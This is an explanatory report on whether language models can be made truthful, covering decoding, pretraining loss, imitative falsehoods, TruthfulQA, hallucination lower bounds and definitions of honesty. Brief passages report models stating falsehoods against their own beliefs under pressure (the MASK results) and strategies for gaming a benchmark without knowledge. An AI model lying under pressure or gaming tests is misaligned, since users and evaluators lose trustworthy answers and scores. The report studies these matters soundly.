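# Whether language models can be made to say only what is true

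## Likely, plausible and true continuations

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on very large ones. People ask these assistants for facts and often get them, but they also get false statements that read well. In early 2023 two American lawyers used ChatGPT to prepare a filing against an airline. The filing cited precedents that did not exist, and a judge fined both lawyers, as Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023) recount in *Language Models*, a guide for newcomers. Explaining such statements requires knowing how a model produces text and what its developers train it to do.

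### How a model produces text

A model's developers first choose a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They start with single characters and repeatedly add the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens as a new token until the vocabulary is large enough. A common word becomes a single token, while a rare one is split into several.

Given some text, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1. Serrano and colleagues use the example "The Declaration of Independence was signed by the Second Continental Congress in the year". A good model gives "1776" a high probability and "1501" a very low one. In practice no token gets a probability of exactly zero. The model can therefore produce any text, true or false, and the important question is how often it produces false text.

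A program generates text one token at a time, adding each token to the text and running the model again on the result. The added tokens form the continuation. The program can pick the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding, or it can sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. When sampling, it can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T, by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at a temperature of 2. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

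Temperature never changes the order of the candidates. If the top-ranked answer is false, lowering the temperature makes that answer more likely. At higher temperatures, the same model can give both right and wrong answers to the same question. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question asking for the name of a dwarf who is a chief character in *The Lord of the Rings*. Three of ten sampled answers are correct (Gimli) and seven are wrong.

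A text's likelihood under a model is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. Conversely, a probability distribution over whole texts determines the probability of every next token. For this reason, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give little weight to the description of models as autocomplete. Human speakers also produce one word at a time. The researchers attribute errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, regardless of the order in which it produces words.

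### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they take a very large collection of text and adjust the model's parameters (billions of numbers that determine its output) so that the model predicts that text better. The measure of how badly it predicts is the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat{p}(x)]$$

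Here $x$ is a piece of text, $p$ is the distribution that the training text comes from, and $\hat{p}(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to $x$. The loss is the average of $-\log \hat{p}(x)$. A text adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it probability 1, 0.69 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01, so the model is penalized heavily for giving almost no probability to something a person wrote. Training software adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss.

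Lowering the loss makes the training text more probable under the model and, because probabilities add up to 1, makes other text less probable. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that after a certain phrase 95 writers in 100 use one word and 5 use another. If the model gives the first word probability $q$, the average loss at that point is $-0.95 \log q - 0.05 \log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = 0.95$. The calculation is the same whichever word makes the sentence true. Training can still favor truth indirectly, because where most writers get a fact right, a model that has absorbed the fact predicts their text better. Serrano and colleagues argue that past a certain point a model cannot keep improving its predictions without absorbing some knowledge of the world.

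Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a quiz question, it may well continue with more quiz questions. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the same model can be used to predict text that people write or to generate new text, and that users want different things in the two cases. Pretraining optimizes the model for prediction, and a model that predicts human writing should assign some probability to human mistakes, even though someone who asks it a question has no use for them.

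The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on instructions paired with the responses they want. They also use rewards, for instance by collecting human judgments of which answer is better and adjusting the parameters to favor such answers. The assistant still draws tokens from a probability distribution, but the distribution no longer simply approximates the text of the web. Kalai and colleagues describe one aim of this stage as producing a model that does not output confident falsehoods, except when a user asks for something like fiction.

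### Five words that come apart

*Likely* refers to the probability that the model computes for a text. This number is useful mainly for comparing candidates for the same place, because any long text has a minute probability: 200 tokens with a probability of one half each have a joint probability below one in 10<sup>60</sup>. A text is *plausible* if a reader or the model would rate it as something that could well stand there, whether or not it is true. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. All three dates are plausible, although a model with no information about him should give any particular date a probability of only about 1 in 365.

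*True* needs no theory of truth for present purposes. Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a long paper on standards for what AI systems assert, make do with the minimal rule that the statement "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. *Truthful* and *honest* then describe a speaker. A truthful system states something only if it is true, and an honest system states something only if the system itself believes it. Evans and colleagues add a third property, being undeluded, which means believing only what is true:

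$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$
$$\text{Honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$
$$\text{Undeluded: } \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

The second and third lines together imply the first, so a system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, but one that is only honest may still say false things.

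"The Declaration of Independence contains no recipe for lentil soup" is true, but its likelihood is tiny because hardly anyone would write it. "If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck" is false, but people often write it. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) got this answer from the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020, when they asked it about mirrors for *TruthfulQA*, a test of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. They call such an answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has a high likelihood on the training text.

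A traveler who misremembers a timetable and says the train leaves at nine is honest but wrong. A speaker can also be dishonest while saying something true. Suppose a man wants to keep a friend away from a party, so he tells her it is off, though he believes it is on. He does not know that the host canceled it an hour ago. Whether he lied depends on the definition. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends the hearer to accept, so the man lied. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for truth, so a true statement like his would not count. They leave belief out deliberately, because it is unclear how to ascribe beliefs to many AI systems and because the harm of a falsehood does not depend on what the speaker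 believes.

As a working definition of a model's belief, Ren and colleagues use the answer it gives consistently when asked about the same matter three times in neutral wording and twice more through indirect yes-or-no questions. They compare this belief with what the model stated earlier, in reply to a prompt that gave it a reason to say something false. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60), so accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions as models grow. The models date from early 2025 or before and were tested in situations designed to elicit false statements, so the figures don't show how often an assistant misstates its beliefs when someone simply asks it a question.

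Researchers use "truthful" and "honest" in different senses, which causes a fair amount of confusion. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values it wants the model to have. The essay *Model Integrity and Character* quotes the document's definition of "truthful": Claude "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true". In this report's terms, that is honesty. Yang and colleagues use "honesty" to mean answering the questions a model can answer and declining the rest.

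A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement produced by a model. The term is standard, though some object that it makes a model sound like a person, and Kalai and colleagues, who use the term, note that the phenomenon has little in common with human perceptual experience. Some researchers instead define it as output without support in the training data or the user's request. Under that definition, a hallucination can be true by luck.

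*Abstention* is saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to assert an answer. A model can abstain too much or too little. Yang and colleagues measure excessive abstention by counting how often a model trained to admit ignorance declines questions that it answered correctly before that training.

*Calibration* is agreement between probabilities and outcomes. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. A well-calibrated model can still make false statements. If it has no information about someone's birthday, the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, and a date sampled from that distribution will be wrong 364 times in 365.

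### What "only true continuations" can mean

A requirement that a model produce only true continuations cannot be applied literally, because many continuations are neither true nor false. Only complete claims can be true or false, which excludes a first token such as "1776" by itself and any half-finished sentence. Many good continuations contain no claims. They include questions such as "Which airport are you flying from?", orders such as "Close the window", and jokes that work without anyone taking them for reports. A filter that passed only true sentences would block all of these, including the questions an assistant sometimes has to ask before it can answer correctly.

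The opening line of a novel about an invented detective looks like a claim, but it describes nothing that happened and deceives nobody. Researchers and developers therefore set such cases aside. Ren and colleagues leave out obvious role-play and requests such as "Say that the Moon is made of cheese". Anthropic's category of "performative assertions" covers playing devil's advocate or speaking as a character, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. The exemption depends on the request, not the topic. One question in *TruthfulQA* asks for a reasonable defense against a suspected vampire "in real life". GPT-3's answer, to invite the suspect in and then use a stake, counts as false because the question was about the real world.

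Even a plain factual claim has to be interpreted before it can be judged. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" refers to height and false if it refers to volume. Evans and colleagues propose weighting each reading by how likely a listener is to take it that way, and splitting a statement that makes several claims into parts to be judged in context. Judges can also make mistakes. Lin and colleagues count a claim as true only if it describes the literal truth about the real world, so they count "Libras have friendly personalities" as false. They showed an outside researcher 100 of their questions, each with one true and one false answer, and the researcher disagreed with them on 7 about which answer was true. They suspect that some of these disagreements were the researcher's own mistakes. Either way, any practical test measures what a given judge accepts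 as true, which can differ from what is true.

From here on, the target is therefore only that the claims a model makes in answer to a request for fact should be true. A model can meet this target by abstaining every time, so a test of truthfulness must also measure how much the model tells the user. In *TruthfulQA*, the human participant's answers were true for 94% of the questions, but both true and informative for only 87%. The target also doesn't cover a model that deceives by selecting accurate facts to create a false impression. Evans and colleagues treat this as a failure of truthfulness in a broader sense that is much harder to specify.

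This restricted target raises two questions. The first is whether training pushes models toward plausible answers even when they are not true, and does so strongly enough to justify the philosophers who call ChatGPT's output bullshit, Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for its truth. The second is whether developers can remove that push, by further training or by letting through only the statements that a separate checker accepts, and how much a model could still tell its users if they did.

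## The argument from likelihood to plausibility

The argument that training pushes models toward plausible rather than true output has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Pretraining adjusts a model to match the probabilities of human text as closely as possible.
2. Human text contains falsehood, fiction and bluff as well as truth.
3. Where the likely continuation and the true one differ, pretraining favors the likely one.
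4. So a pretrained model favors plausible continuations over true ones.

The premise about matching human text describes the goal of pretraining, which real models don't fully achieve. Lin and colleagues report that GPT-3 gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123 (the correct answer is 152,643). Hardly anyone would write 14812 there, so the error comes from a poor match to human text, and better training should make it rarer. But a model repeats an imitative falsehood more reliably as its match to human text improves. The premise also covers only pretraining. Applying the conclusion to an assistant such as ChatGPT requires the further assumption that post-training leaves the tendency in place or introduces one of its own.

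People do write false things, but the second premise groups together kinds of text that matter in different ways. Fiction is a problem only when a model repeats it in answers about the real world, as when GPT-3 answered that all artificial intelligences currently follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Bluffing has a subtler effect. People who don't know an answer can guess confidently or write nothing, and either way they leave little text that admits ignorance. The premise also omits all the text that corrects falsehoods. For any given question, what matters is how often the relevant kind of text is correct, which can't be inferred just from the presence of errors on the web.

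The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which is correct in that the cross-entropy loss has no term for truth. But "favors" suggests that the model always gives the likelier answer, whereas a model that matches frequencies also gives the less likely answer, in proportion to its frequency in the training text. How often the model produces a falsehood therefore depends on the proportions of true and false answers in that text, the decoding method and the prompt.

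### A worked example

Suppose the training text contains many answers to the question "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" In this invented example, 60% of the answers are correct (nothing in particular happens) and 40% are the myth that you get arthritis. For now, each of the two answers is always worded the same way.

A perfectly trained model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the myth 0.4. Sampled 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, it produces the myth about 400 times. With greedy decoding it gives the correct answer every time, so it is more accurate than the text it learned from. If the probabilities are reversed, sampling produces the myth about 600 times and greedy decoding produces it every time.

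The prompt can change this again. Keep the case where only 40% of the answers are correct, and suppose that a fifth of them come from encyclopedias, which are right 96% of the time, and the rest from forums, which are right 26% of the time. (The total is still 40%, since 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.40.) A perfectly trained model matches the frequencies in text that begins the way the prompt does. If the prompt affects the answer only through the kind of source it suggests, the probability of an answer $a$ is

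$$P(a \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{prompt})\,P(a \mid s)$$

where $s$ runs over the kinds of source. If the prompt looks enough like an encyclopedia to give that source a probability of 0.9, the correct answer gets 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.89.

| Training text and prompt | Correct answers when sampling | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% correct, neutral prompt | 60% | correct |
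| 40% correct, neutral prompt | 40% | myth |
| 40% correct, prompt like an encyclopedia | 89% | correct |
| 40% correct, prompt clearly from a forum | 26% | myth |

People word the same answer in many ways, which can make greedy decoding fail. Suppose that in the earlier example, where 60% of the text is correct, the correct answers are split evenly among the openings "Nothing", "No" and "It", while every statement of the myth begins with "You". Each correct opening then has a probability of 0.2 and "You" has 0.4, so greedy decoding picks "You" and begins to state the myth, even though most writers were right.

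Some experimental evidence suggests that models follow frequency in this way. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems, some solved correctly and others solved by a consistent false rule. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the models rated the false solution above the correct one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, they did so in 90%.

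The argument supports only the conclusion that a well-trained base model produces a falsehood about as often as people write it in texts that begin like the prompt. This is weaker than saying that the model favors plausibility over truth. If most writers answer a plain question correctly, the model should mostly do so too.

### TruthfulQA and its decline

Lin and colleagues wanted questions on which the likely answer differs from the true one, so they tested draft questions for *TruthfulQA* on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and they wrote another 380 without testing them on the model. The models answered by greedy decoding, usually after a prompt of unrelated trivia questions. The researchers judged the answers by hand and counted "No comment" as true.

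The best model result was 58% true answers, compared with 94% for the human participant. It came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. With that prompt, 42% of its answers were both false and informative, against 6% of the participant's. The finding that drew most attention was that larger models did worse. For GPT-3 with the standard prompt, the percentages were:

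| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |

The likelihood argument predicts that truthfulness will fall as models grow, because a larger model matches its training text more closely, myths included. But the small models scored well partly by saying little, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with size. Throwing out questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly also put that model at a disadvantage. On the 380 questions not tried on that model beforehand, the average truth score (the judges' probability that an answer is true) fell from 0.38 for the smallest model to 0.26 for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, then rose to 0.28 for the largest.

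Two checks still support the explanation from imitation. In GPT-Neo/J, a model family not used in the filtering, the smallest model gave true answers 43.6% of the time and the largest 26.8%. And when the researchers changed one to three words in a question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so odd phrasing probably didn't cause their lower scores on the original questions. The results are good evidence that the models repeated common myths, but weaker evidence that size by itself made them much less truthful.

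The trend did not last. Newer models soon beat these scores using human feedback, a web browser or training text filtered for scientific sources. At the largest sizes, scores on a multiple-choice version rose with size again, but slowly. Lin and colleagues calculated that if scores kept rising in a straight line, an InstructGPT model (GPT-3 after training on human preferences) would need 10<sup>20</sup> parameters to reach 48%, though they expected faster progress in practice. In January 2025, Evans, Chua and Lin judged in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance on a new version with two choices per question.

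Evans, Chua and Lin add that recent base models also seem to improve with size, although they were unsure whether this holds when models answer in their own words. This is compatible with the likelihood argument, since a larger model may better infer from the prompt that a careful source is speaking, and newer training text may contain more corrections of the myths. They also found that chat models score well above base models of similar general ability, which they attribute to post-training.

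Meanwhile, researchers were finding ways to score well without knowing anything about the subject. The original multiple-choice version often included several wrong options that paraphrased one another, so a test-taker could eliminate them all or pick the odd one out. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that such strategies could in theory score 79.6% with the question hidden. The two-choice version was introduced to fix this. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, which suggests that they had not been relying on these strategies.

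In the new version, too, surface features of the answers help reveal which are true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six such features, including length and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Most of the signal came from negation, because the questions presuppose myths and the true answer is often that nothing happens. The word "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. They also cite an experiment by Chandak and colleagues in which a small language model, trained on the answer choices alone, reached 83% accuracy.

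This doesn't prove that models got their scores by using such cues. On a cleaned set of 476 questions, where the classifier's accuracy dropped to 52.2%, Namjoo and colleagues found that 14 openly available models ranked in much the same order as on the full set. But a middling score could now come from surface cues alone, and a high one could come from memorization. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that the test has leaked into training data. Scores can also be too low. In *TriEval* (2026), which used only 30 of the questions, Claude Haiku scored 0% because it wrote explanations where the scoring procedure expected a single letter. *TruthfulQA* is still a good record of how 2021 models behaved, but it is a poor guide to current ones.

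### What "strategizing" could mean

People sometimes go further and say that a model strategizes toward plausibility. This could mean that training selects for plausible output, that the model imitates whatever speaker the context suggests, or that it plans to sound right. The evidence for each is different.

If the claim is about selection, "strategizes" is a loose word for what training does. Training keeps the parameter settings that predict human text well. Where human text is often false, those settings produce falsehoods, even if the model has no goal. Evidence for this must show that false answers follow the frequencies in the training text and change when someone changes those frequencies. Krestnikov's models meet that test in a small mathematical setting. The likelihood argument directly supports this reading.

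The idea that a model plays a speaker comes from a line of work that includes *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues. They distinguish a simulator, which is the base model with its sampling procedure and a user interface, from the simulacra, the characters in the text it generates. A simulacrum may argue, boast or lie. They write that the simulator "has no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense". On this view, the answer that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis can accurately portray someone who believes it. The earlier calculation with encyclopedias and forums applies here too, with speakers in place of sources. Predicting human text well requires working out who is likely to be speaking, so the likelihood argument also supports this reading, as long as the context contains clues about the speaker.

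One can test this argument by keeping the question the same and changing the speaker that the prompt suggests. Lin and colleagues did roughly this with the largest GPT-3. A prompt that encouraged truthful answers raised the share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, and one that discouraged them lowered it to 12.5%. Most of the gain came from answers that were true but uninformative, since the share that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%. The encouraging prompt seems to have led the model to imitate a more cautious speaker rather than a more knowledgeable one.

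The claim that a model plans to sound right is much stronger. The model would have to represent how a reader will react and choose its words to get a favorable reaction. To show this, researchers would need to find either that answers change with what the reader can check, in ways that the frequencies in the training text don't explain, or that an internal estimate of the reader's reaction affects the output. The likelihood argument doesn't support this claim, because there is no reader to convince during pretraining. The next token is already fixed, and training doesn't reward the model for making a different one look good. A model that continues a con artist's letter may well need to represent the con artist's plan, but that plan belongs to one character and disappears when the prompt suggests someone else. A case for planning would have to start with post-training, when people or other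 models judge the answers.

### Why truth helps prediction, and where the help ends

The best reply to the argument is that true claims agree with one another. If a battle took place in 1815, that date fits the ages of the generals, the dates of their letters and the order of the treaties that followed. A model that has stored the date can use it to predict text about all of these. If a writer misdates the battle to 1851, that date helps to predict almost nothing else. Training a model to predict text well therefore also pushes it to represent facts.

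Errors also tend to scatter. Suppose only 30% of writers answer some question correctly, and the other 70% divide evenly among 14 wrong answers. A model that only matches these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and each wrong answer 0.05. Greedy decoding then gives the right answer every time, because it is the most common single answer, while sampling is right only 30% of the time.

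Krestnikov's main experiment tested whether models give the truth more probability than its frequency in the training text warrants. Each of 5,000 problems appeared there twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. For each problem, he listed every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced and calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability. A model that only matches frequencies scores 50%, however many kinds of error there are.

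When the errors were random, the correct solutions got 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. Smaller models showed no advantage for correct solutions. When the errors consistently followed one false rule, the correct solutions got 48.8%, or 49.3% when he compared only solutions of equal length. In a related test on models of up to about 3 billion parameters, the figures were around 55% for random errors and 50% for consistent errors. He also found no advantage for truth when he altered Wikipedia paragraphs consistently, for instance by changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo".

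The models are small, and the paper is a preprint by a single author who withdrew several claims from its first version, including that truth's advantage grows with the amount of information needed to store the false rule. He also can't explain one exception, a consistent rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem and lost to the truth, 55.6% to 44.4%. Even so, the overall pattern fits the reply and shows its limits. Truth has a modest advantage over errors that have nothing in common, and little or none over errors that are consistent with each other. Astrology, conspiracy theories and the worlds of popular novels are each fairly consistent, as are many myths, which people repeat in nearly the same words.

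There is a further gap between having a fact and stating it. To predict what a flat-earther will write next, a model needs to know what flat-earthers believe, and the actual shape of the Earth is of little use. A model that predicts all kinds of writers well will contain both the fact and the myth, and the context determines which one comes out. (Whether models also mark internally which of the two is true is a separate question.)

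Some recent results suggest that even post-trained models can have the relevant facts and still answer wrongly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote biographical sketches that fit two similar scientists, added one fact that rules out one of them, and asked models to choose. One sketch describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The correct answer is Fermi, although Einstein is the name associated with relativity. Across 2,925 questions and eight setups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. In many cases, the model had answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

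In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Jacob Hilton, a co-author of *TruthfulQA*, uses the term "negligent falsehoods" for false statements that a system should have been able to recognize as probably false. He treats them as failures of alignment rather than of ability. Many of the errors that Hu and colleagues found may be negligent falsehoods. They attribute the errors to frequent associations in the training text overriding the detail in the prompt. They support this with a theorem, but it assumes that the prompt does not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates, which comes close to assuming the result. The questions were also designed to elicit errors, so the error rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The experiment does show that supplying a model with more facts would not remove all of its errors.

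Finally, agreement among true claims does not help a model learn facts that nothing else depends on. Nothing about Adam Kalai's papers or career implies that his birthday is in the autumn. If the date is missing from a model's training text, the model cannot infer it from the rest of that text, even if every sentence is true.

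## What has been proved about unavoidable error

If a person's birthday isn't in a model's training text, the model can guess a date or decline to give one. Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model that closely matches its training text will often guess, and calculated a minimum error rate. Their proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so the false statements can't come from imitating human mistakes. Other researchers have proved results that sound stronger, including one that hallucination is inevitable for every language model. How much each result rules out depends on its assumptions, especially whether the system may say "I don't know".

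### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues start with a set of plausible strings, such as all well-formed answers to questions about birthdays. Each string is either valid (the set $\mathcal{V}$) or an error (the set $\mathcal{E}$), and "I don't know" counts as valid. The training distribution $p$ gives all its probability to valid strings. The model's error rate is the total probability that it gives to errors:

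$$\text{err} = \hat{p}(\mathcal{E})$$

They compare generating text with a task that looks easier, which they call Is-It-Valid. A fair coin flip decides whether a string is drawn from the training distribution or picked uniformly at random from the errors. A classifier is given the string and has to determine whether it is valid.

Any language model can be turned into such a classifier by calling a string valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of errors, and an error otherwise. The misclassification rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, is how often this classifier is wrong. The classifier is needed only for the proof. A model that rarely generates errors must give them low probabilities, so its probabilities would also be good at telling valid strings from errors. If no classifier can tell them apart, the model must therefore generate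 errors.

The proof treats strings above and below the threshold separately.

Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the errors that the model generates with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Each of these comes up in the test with probability $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$, since the coin must land tails and the tester must then pick that error from the $|\mathcal{E}|$ possible errors. The model is therefore more than twice as likely to generate each one as the tester is to present it. So the model's total probability of generating these errors is at least twice the misclassification rate above the threshold.

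Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid strings to which the model gives too little probability. Suppose these strings make up a share $b$ of the training text. The coin lands heads half the time, so they contribute $b/2$ to the misclassification rate, and twice that is $b$. Suppose also that the model generates strings from below the threshold about as often as they occur in the training text, with a discrepancy of $\delta$, so that their total probability is at least $b - \delta$. Valid strings account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this total, because there are only $|\mathcal{V}|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ here. The rest, at least $b - \delta - |\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, must come from errors.

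Adding the two parts gives

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The bound is nearly tight for a single unseen birthday. If we ignore "I don't know", there is one valid date and 364 wrong ones. Suppose the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which the tester picks half the time, so the misclassification rate is one half. No string is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is zero. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

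The version with prompts has the same form, but its ratio is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. True-or-false questions have only one wrong answer, so the ratio is at least 1 and the formula guarantees nothing. The formula is useful when prompts have many more wrong responses than valid ones.

### Why training keeps the calibration term small

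The term $\delta$ measures calibration at one threshold. It is the difference between how often strings above the threshold occur in the training text and how often the model generates them. An auditor could estimate it by sampling from the training text and the model. A small $\delta$ is a weak requirement, since a model that gives every plausible string the same probability has a $\delta$ of zero even though it contains no knowledge.

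Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small because a large value means that an easy improvement is still available. Suppose the strings above the threshold make up a share $a$ of the training text, and the model generates them with total probability $\hat{a}$. Multiply the probabilities of all these strings by a factor $s$, then rescale everything to add up to 1. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(1) - a \ln s + \ln(1 - \hat{a} + s\hat{a})$$

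The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is $\hat{a} - a$, and its size is $\delta$. If the model gives these strings 70% of its probability but they make up 60% of the text, the slope is 0.1, and a small reduction in $s$ lowers the loss. At a minimum of the loss, the slope must be zero, so $\delta$ is zero too. The argument assumes that training gets close to a minimum and that the model is flexible enough to make roughly this adjustment. Both assumptions are reasonable for large networks but have not been proved.

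Kalai and colleagues support the assumption with OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This evidence is indirect because the measurements come from four-option multiple-choice questions, whereas the theorem concerns statements that a model generates freely.

### Birthdays and the facts seen once

The formula becomes more concrete for facts that follow no pattern. In what Kalai and colleagues call the arbitrary-facts setting, the correct answer to each question is chosen at random, independently of the others. The training text gives that answer with some probability and "I don't know" otherwise. A model can memorize every answer that appears in the training text. When an answer never appears there, the model's probabilities cannot depend on it, just as if it had been chosen after training ended, so no classifier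 does better than chance on those questions.

The error rate therefore depends on how likely a question is to concern someone whose birthday the training text never gave. Nobody can count the missing birthdays directly, but in 1953 I. J. Good published a way to estimate this probability, which he credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once. Good's estimate is that her next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. This is because any of the 100 was equally likely to be the last one she caught. If it was one of the 20, its species was new to her; otherwise, she had already caught another of the same species. So her last butterfly had a 20% chance of belonging to a new species, and the chance for her next one should be about the same.

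The singleton rate is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. For example, the number of people whose birthdays appear once indicates how many other people's birthdays the text has missed. The model can memorize the birthdays that appear once, so it doesn't have to get those wrong.

Let $\text{sr}$ be the singleton rate and $m$ the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

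$$\text{err} \;\geq\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

The 2 appears because each question has two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know". The term with $N$ accounts for the randomness in which examples end up in the training text. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so the minimum cannot be much higher than that. The algorithm memorizes what it has seen and, for people it has not seen, guesses evenly among the dates.

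Take a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and a calibration term of zero:

| Training examples | Deduction for valid responses | Deduction for chance | Guaranteed minimum error | Error of the calibrated algorithm, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the deductions use up the whole 20% and the formula guarantees nothing. $N$ counts only examples of the relevant kind, such as statements about birthdays, not all the training text. The error rate also applies only if users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text discusses them. Someone who asks mainly about famous people will see fewer errors, because a birthday like Einstein's appears many times in that text.

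### Which errors the singleton rate explains

Kalai and Vempala gave the first form of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). That version did not cover prompts or "I don't know" answers. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that a certain woman ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. If half of such facts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should make up about half of the statements of this kind that it generates.

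Few research articles, however, are mentioned only once in a large collection of web text, because authors, universities and indexes all list them. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce invented references, or to produce errors in arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn. Court precedents, which ChatGPT invented for the two American lawyers, are probably similar to articles, since later judgments and commentaries cite many decisions. Some of the best-known hallucinations therefore need another explanation.

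Kalai and Vempala mention that a model may be too small to store everything in its training text, and that this is a possible cause of invented references. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) addresses this cause with a theorem about the memory needed to tell members of a set from non-members. A model can also make errors because it is badly suited to a task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. V3 probably miscounted partly because it received the word as a few multi-letter tokens.

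Models also make errors when the prompt contains everything they need. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 questions about everyday choices in which an obvious cue points to the wrong option. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. On the 500 questions, error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Missing information doesn't make these errors unavoidable, and the spread between models suggests that better training can remove many of them.

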